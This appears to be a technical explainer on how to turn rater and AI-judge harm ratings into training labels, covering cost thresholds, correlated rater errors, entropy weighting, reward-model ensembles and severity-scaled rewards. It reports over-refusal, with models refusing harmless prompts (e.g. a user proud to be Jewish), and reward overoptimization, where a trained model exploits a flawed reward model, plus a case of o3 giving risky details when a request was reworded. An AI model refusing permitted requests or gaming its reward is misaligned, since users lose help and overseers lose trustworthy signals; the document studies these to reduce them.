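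Confidence weighting is particularly risky for harm ratings because it can discount a judge that assigns a high probability to serious harm. The paper calculates a judge's confidence as 1/(1 + variance), using the probabilities that the judge assigns to each score from 1 to 5. Suppose 5 means very harmful, and one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 1, so its weight is 1. A second judge is evenly split between 1 and 5, so its expected score is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. Weighting by confidence lowers the average score from 2 to 1.33.

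### Giving less weight to unpredictable safety rules

A developer can also have an AI judge score each response against several safety rules, such as respecting privacy or avoiding discrimination, and then combine the scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, propose a method called ENCORE for choosing the weights. Entropy measures how evenly a rule's scores are spread over the possible values:

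*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of responses that get each score. It is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−*H*/2), so rules with more evenly spread scores count for less.

The method is based on the observation that rules with higher entropy were less accurate. Llama 3 70B scored pairs of responses on ten rules, and Li, Chen and colleagues measured each rule's accuracy by how often the response that people preferred got the better score. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.84 on Anthropic's dataset. In a later test with 20 rules and a smaller judge, it was −0.89.

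On the safety section of RewardBench, a test of reward models, ENCORE judged 88.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights chosen by a small neural network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the other four, the two methods differed by at most about two percentage points.

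Entropy measures how much scores vary across responses, so it resembles rater spread more than repeat inconsistency. A perfect rule could give every preferred response a 1 and every rejected one a 0, which would make its entropy log 2, the highest possible with two scores. A rule that gave everything a 1 would have zero entropy and get 41% more weight, even though it couldn't distinguish any two responses. Li, Chen and colleagues consider constant scores unlikely in practice and suggest that they may sometimes reflect justified confidence. But a rule about a rare harm could come close to constant scores, because nearly every response would pass it.

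The paper also proves that a maximally entropic rule gets almost no weight if the developer learns the weights from people's choices. The proof assumes that such a rule doesn't give better responses higher scores, which high entropy alone doesn't guarantee. *ENCORE*, the published version (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), extends the argument to rules whose scores are only partly noise, and describes entropy as a proxy for how informative a rule is. Whether it is a good proxy depends on the rules and the judge, so a developer should check it against human choices before relying on it.

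Using the same formula to weight human raters would be risky. Rater C from the first section, who rated everything between 35 and 55, could easily get more weight than rater A, who used most of the scale.

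## Setting the label when a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

A majority vote among competent raters gives a miss and a false alarm about equal weight. For bomb-making instructions, a miss is probably much worse. A developer who can estimate how much worse can work out which label to give.

### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, given everything the developer knows about it. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, labelling the item safe has an expected cost of *pM*, and labelling it harmful has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The harmful label is cheaper when

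*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, and a developer can set different ratios for different topics.

This threshold applies to the probability of harm, not to the share of raters who flag the item. Suppose raters mistakenly flag safe items 10% of the time. If a developer had 100 raters per item and labelled an item harmful whenever at least 10% of them flagged it, the developer would mislabel about half of the safe items.

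### How many flags are enough

Suppose five raters judge each item independently. Each rater flags 70% of harmful items and 10% of safe ones, and 10% of all items are harmful. Before any ratings, the odds of harm are 1 to 9. Each flag multiplies the odds by 7 (0.7 ÷ 0.1), and each "safe" answer divides them by 3 (0.9 ÷ 0.3). Two flags and three "safe" answers give odds of 7² ÷ 3³ ÷ 9, or about 0.2, a 17% probability of harm.

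| Flags out of five | Probability that the item is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 99% |
| 5 | over 99.9% |

At nine to one, two flags are enough for a harmful label. At equal costs, the developer needs three, which is a majority.

The developer needs only a rough estimate of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. With these raters, requiring two flags is right if a miss is between about 5 and 104 times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring a majority is right if it is between a quarter as bad and five times as bad.

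The share of harmful items matters more. If only 1% of items are harmful, an item with two flags has a 2% chance of being harmful, and an item with three has a 28% chance. A developer who considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore require three flags. A rule that suits a dataset with many harmful items can label too many items harmful in ordinary traffic.

The table compares how three rules perform with careful raters and with permissive raters, who flag only 40% of harmful items. Both groups flag 10% of safe items. The totals are for 10,000 items, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9.

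| Flags required | Caught by careful raters | Caught by permissive raters | False alarms | Cost, careful raters | Cost, permissive raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 92% | 41% | 3,707 | 4,385 |
| 2 | 97% | 66% | 8.1% | 1,010 | 3,766 |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 32% | 0.9% | 1,545 | 6,220 |

With permissive raters, a majority vote misses two-thirds of harmful items. The two-flag rule still misses a third, and it labels about nine times as many safe items harmful. Even with careful raters, 43% of the items the two-flag rule labels harmful are safe.

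Permissive raters may also flag fewer safe items. If they flag only 3% of safe items, an item with a single flag has an 18% probability of being harmful, so a developer who considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false alarm should require only one flag. That rule would catch 92% of harmful items and mislabel 14% of safe ones as harmful. If less consistent raters are more permissive, as the PluriHarms analysis suggests, a developer who replaces some of them should recalculate how many flags to require.

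### When raters make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose instead that a third of harmful items need specialist knowledge, and raters flag those 30% of the time and other harmful items 90% of the time. Suppose also that a tenth of safe items look alarming, and raters flag those 55% of the time and other safe items 5% of the time. On average, raters still flag 70% of harmful items and 10% of safe ones.

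| Flags out of five | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 81% | 23% |
| 4 | 99% | 55% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 90% |

A third flag now adds little evidence of harm, because a safe item that looks alarming often gets three. If a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer now needs four flags instead of three to label an item harmful. An item with five "safe" answers also has a probability of harm nearly 20 times higher than before.

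At nine to one, two flags are still enough, but the rule catches only 82% of harmful items instead of 97%, and its false alarm rate rises from 8.1% to 10.7%. The false alarm rate for a majority vote rises from 0.9% to 6%.

A developer can avoid the independence assumption by checking a sample. Specialists could judge 200 items that each received exactly two flags, and the share they find harmful would be a direct estimate of *p*. If that share is 17%, its standard error is under 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare with a threshold of 10%. This works only if the specialists don't miss the same harms as the raters.

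### Severity on a 0–100 scale

Suppose each point by which a label understates an item's severity is nine times as bad as each point by which it overstates it. Raising the label helps if the true severity is higher and hurts if it is lower, so the developer should keep raising it until it is nine times as likely to be too high as too low. The best label is therefore the 90th percentile of the developer's probability distribution for the true severity. In general, it is the *M*/(*M* + *F*) quantile, where *M* and *F* are now the losses per point of understatement and overstatement.

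This agrees with the two-class threshold, because the 90th percentile is above 50 when there is more than a 10% chance that the true severity is above 50.

The 90th percentile of the raters' answers differs from the 90th percentile of the uncertainty about true severity, defined here as the average rating in the intended population. The self-harm exchange received ratings of 10, 20, 40, 85 and 100, which have a mean of 51 and a standard error of about 18. If the uncertainty about true severity is roughly bell-shaped, its 90th percentile is about 74. The 90th percentile of the ratings themselves is 94 or 100, depending on how the developer calculates it.

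With 100 ratings that have the same mean and spread, the standard error falls to 4 and the 90th percentile of the uncertainty about the mean falls to 56. The 90th percentile of the ratings stays near the top of the scale, because adding raters doesn't reduce their disagreement.

The ratings can also understate the uncertainty. If five people without chemistry training all rate a chemistry answer 20, every percentile of their ratings is 20. A developer who knows that chemists often rate such answers above 70 should use a much higher label.

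The two quantiles are easy to confuse in training. A reward model can learn a 90th percentile directly if its penalty is nine times as large for scores that are too low as for scores that are too high. But it learns the 90th percentile of whatever labels it gets. For the earlier prompt that 70% of people rate 10 and 30% rate 90, it learns 90 from individual ratings, 58 from the means of five-rater panels and 39 from the means of 100-rater panels. Prompts would look more harmful just because fewer people rated them.

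### Mistakes of fact and differences in values

The probability of harm has a clear meaning when raters can be wrong about a fact. Suppose a chatbot recommends mixing two cleaning products. The mixture either gives off a toxic gas or it doesn't, and flags from two of five raters are evidence that it does.

Suppose the chatbot tells a joke about a religion. All five raters understand the joke, and two find it hateful. No hidden fact will settle the matter, so the two flags only show that some people object. If 40% of the population finds the joke hateful, 66% of panels will label it harmful under the two-flag rule, compared with 32% under a majority vote. Under the two-flag rule, half of panels will label it harmful even if only 31% of people find it hateful.

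These are the same percentages as for permissive raters who catch 40% of harmful items. In that case the rule identified harm that most raters had missed, but here it puts a minority's standard ahead of the majority's. That may be the right choice, for example if the joke insults the people who object to it. But making that choice means deciding whose judgement counts, and calling the threshold a cost ratio hides the developer's decision.

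A better model of rater error doesn't remove the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' answers with no real opinion behind them and those that depend on the wording need different treatment, not just extra parameters in one model of noise. Sincere differences in values also need their own treatment. A developer can ask raters two questions, such as whether a chatbot's answer could help someone cause injury and whether the chatbot should give it anyway. The developer can then apply the cost threshold to the first question and decide separately how to weigh views on the second.

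Raters may also have applied their own cost ratio. Mishra and colleagues allow that even expert raters, who follow prescribed rules, may have a personal threshold for "unsafe". If the guidelines tell raters to flag anything doubtful, some will flag items they think are only 20% likely to be harmful. The two-flag rule then adds caution to flags that are already cautious.

### What strict labels cost

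False alarms teach a reward model to penalize harmless answers. The language model may then refuse harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Mishra and colleagues warn that training on uncalibrated ratings can lead to this kind of exaggerated caution.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and unsafe answers in 21 open-weight language models, two of which also served as judges. The table gives results for four of the models on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. The last two columns apply the nine-to-one cost ratio to 1,000 prompts.

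| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Cost if 10% of prompts are harmful | Cost if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 9 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 103 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 270 | 29 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 472 | 413 |

If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the strict Llama model has a lower weighted error than the permissive DeepSeek model when 10% of prompts are harmful, but almost four times the weighted error when only 1% are. The two models are equal at about 4%. Ordinary harmless prompts trigger fewer refusals than the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, so the table overstates the penalty for strictness in everyday use.

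Across the 21 models, over-refusal and unsafe answers had a correlation of −0.03, though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Strictness doesn't guarantee safety, and Airavata did badly on both measures. A weak model can make both errors often because it is bad at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Within any given model, changing the threshold still trades one error for the other.

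Hasan and Biswas found that the judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about unsafe answers, so the first column of percentages is more reliable than the second. They also found that refusals affected some groups more than others, which means strict labels can restrict the people they are meant to protect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and in one example Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish.

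The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2025, reports much lower over-refusal rates in the company's own tests, at 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for its predecessor, Opus 4. The margins of error overlap, so there may have been no real increase. Opus 4.1 also responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from Opus 4's 97.27%.

*Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, reports that the later Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, mostly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The commentary gives 0.13% for Opus 4.1 instead of 0.08%, so comparing figures from different reports isn't safe without checking that the tests match.

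In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

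All these figures describe finished models, whose developers made many choices besides how to label harm. They show that over-refusal varies and that developers can keep it low, but they don't show how much a stricter label threshold would raise it.

A developer who measures only harm won't see the downside of strict labeling. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) warns that comparisons of harm scores also need refusal rates, because its harmfulness scale puts refusals in the lowest category. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a scale.

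### Weighting the training loss

Instead of changing labels, a developer can make the reward model's mistakes on harmful items more expensive during training. If the usual penalty is −log(*p*), the developer multiplies it by nine for items labelled harmful. For a group of similar items of which a share *q* is labelled harmful, the model's output then becomes

9*q* / (9*q* + 1 − *q*)

When *q* is 10%, this is 50%, so the usual 50% cut-off flags every group in which more than 10% of items are harmful. A flexible model trained without weights would flag the same groups with a 10% cut-off.

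Changing the cut-off is usually simpler, because the model's outputs remain probabilities and the developer can adjust the ratio without retraining. Weighting is more useful when the model is too small to fit all the data, because it uses the limited capacity to avoid misses. For a cost model with a safety limit, weighting adds log 9, or about 2.2, to every cost, which moves the zero point in the same way as strict labels do.

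### Pessimistic reward estimates

Caution can also apply to the reward model's uncertainty. During training, a language model may find answers that the reward model scores too highly. The language model's rewards then keep rising while its answers get worse, a problem called *overoptimization*.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the five rewards for an answer by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people.

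They first tested the combined rewards by generating up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and choosing the one with the highest reward. Ensembles improved the chosen answers by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, averaging the rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest reward or penalizing variance did not.

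In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the trained model's answers. Coste and colleagues note that taking the lowest reward can sometimes be too conservative.

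The experiment tested instruction following rather than harm avoidance, and the flipped labels had no consistent direction. An ensemble trained on the same labels can reveal gaps in what the models learned, but it can't reveal the raters' mistakes. If all five reward models learn from permissive labels, they will probably all give a dangerous answer an acceptable score, and the lowest reward will be almost as wrong as the mean.

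Pessimistic rules also set an implicit cost ratio. If the models' errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of five rewards is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. When the rule takes the lowest reward, adding models therefore makes training more cautious. The strength of a variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose four models give an answer a safety score of 0.8 and the fifth gives it 0.3. With a multiplier of 0.5, the penalty lowers the mean from 0.70 to 0.68. If the same scores were expressed on a 0–100 scale, the same multiplier would lower the mean from 70 to −130.

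Researchers have since tried to reduce the computing resources these methods need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to measure uncertainty with one reward model, because an ensemble requires keeping several in memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) has the ensemble's members share most of one model and takes the lowest reward, which it describes as simpler and better suited to this uncertainty than a mean or a lower confidence bound. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the worst-case rule into direct preference optimization.

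Distributional preference learning lets the developer train on a low point in each answer's predicted range of scores instead of the average. Because that range reflects disagreement between raters, a minority can block an answer if the chosen point is low enough. This helps if the minority has recognized a danger, but it raises the same question about values as the two-flag rule.

### Penalties that grow with severity

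Yes-or-no labels give a mild violation the same penalty as a catastrophic one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made the penalty depend on severity when it trained GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details when a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge looked like an engineering problem, but refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously.

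The new method judges the answer instead. One reward model scores its safety *s* and another its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

*h* × *s*

The value of *s* is 0 for a severe violation, between 0 and 1 for a borderline one, and 1 for a fully compliant answer. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained with the new method. The second model gave safer answers to prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. On clearly malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe overall, and the second model's safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although the researchers suggest these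 extra failures were less severe.

Three to five people also compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. The new model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

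On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But these models differ in many ways besides safety training. Both figures are shares of unsafe answers, so they don't show how often each model gave a dangerous answer.

The matched comparison can't isolate the effect of the severity-scaled penalty. The new method also taught the model to choose between answering fully, answering in general terms and refusing with alternatives, and it rewarded helpful refusals. Any of these changes could have caused some of the improvement.

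The formula also has its own threshold. Suppose a full answer has an *h* of 1, and a cautious alternative has an *h* of 0.6 and an *s* of 1. If the safety model is unsure whether the full answer is a severe violation, and sets that answer's *s* to the probability that it isn't, training favours the full answer as long as the chance of a violation is below 40%. That threshold treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold would be 10% if the cautious alternative had an *h* of 0.9. A severe violation and a safe but useless answer both get a reward of zero, so training doesn't favour the useless answer over the violation.

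Errors in *s* don't cancel when training compares answers to the same prompt, because the formula multiplies them by *h*. If permissive labels raise *s* by 0.2 for two answers, the reward rises by 0.2 for a detailed answer with an *h* of 1 but by only 0.1 for a less detailed one with an *h* of 0.5.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) is another attempt to improve on bare refusals. It steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

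In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) apply the safety reward only to the final answer. On harmful prompts, they reward the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and separately for ending with a safe answer. They hope this helps the model tell ambiguous prompts from dangerous ones. When they instead applied the combined reward to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. They report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among open models of its size and type. The reasoning may contain dangerous material, which is a drawback if users can read it.

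### Adding caution more than once

A developer may apply the same cost ratio at several stages without noticing. Suppose careful, independent raters judge a group of similar items that are all safe. The two-flag rule labels 8.1% of them harmful. A reward model trained on these labels without weighting them gives the items an 8.1% probability of harm, and a system that blocks anything above 10% lets them through.

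If the developer also weights harmful labels by nine during training, the reward model's output rises to 44% and the system blocks every item in the group. A weight of nine followed by a 10% cut-off is equivalent to a 1.2% cut-off without the weighting, or a cost ratio of 81 to 1. The labels already included the nine-to-one ratio, so the system is even more cautious than that. Taking the highest harm score from several reward models would make it more cautious again.

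To avoid this, a developer can train the reward model on estimated probabilities of harm and apply the cost ratio once, when the system chooses whether to answer or refuse. If another stage also needs caution, the developer can test the complete system on harmless prompts with and without that caution. Estimating a refusal rate near 0.2% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 7,700 harmless prompts.
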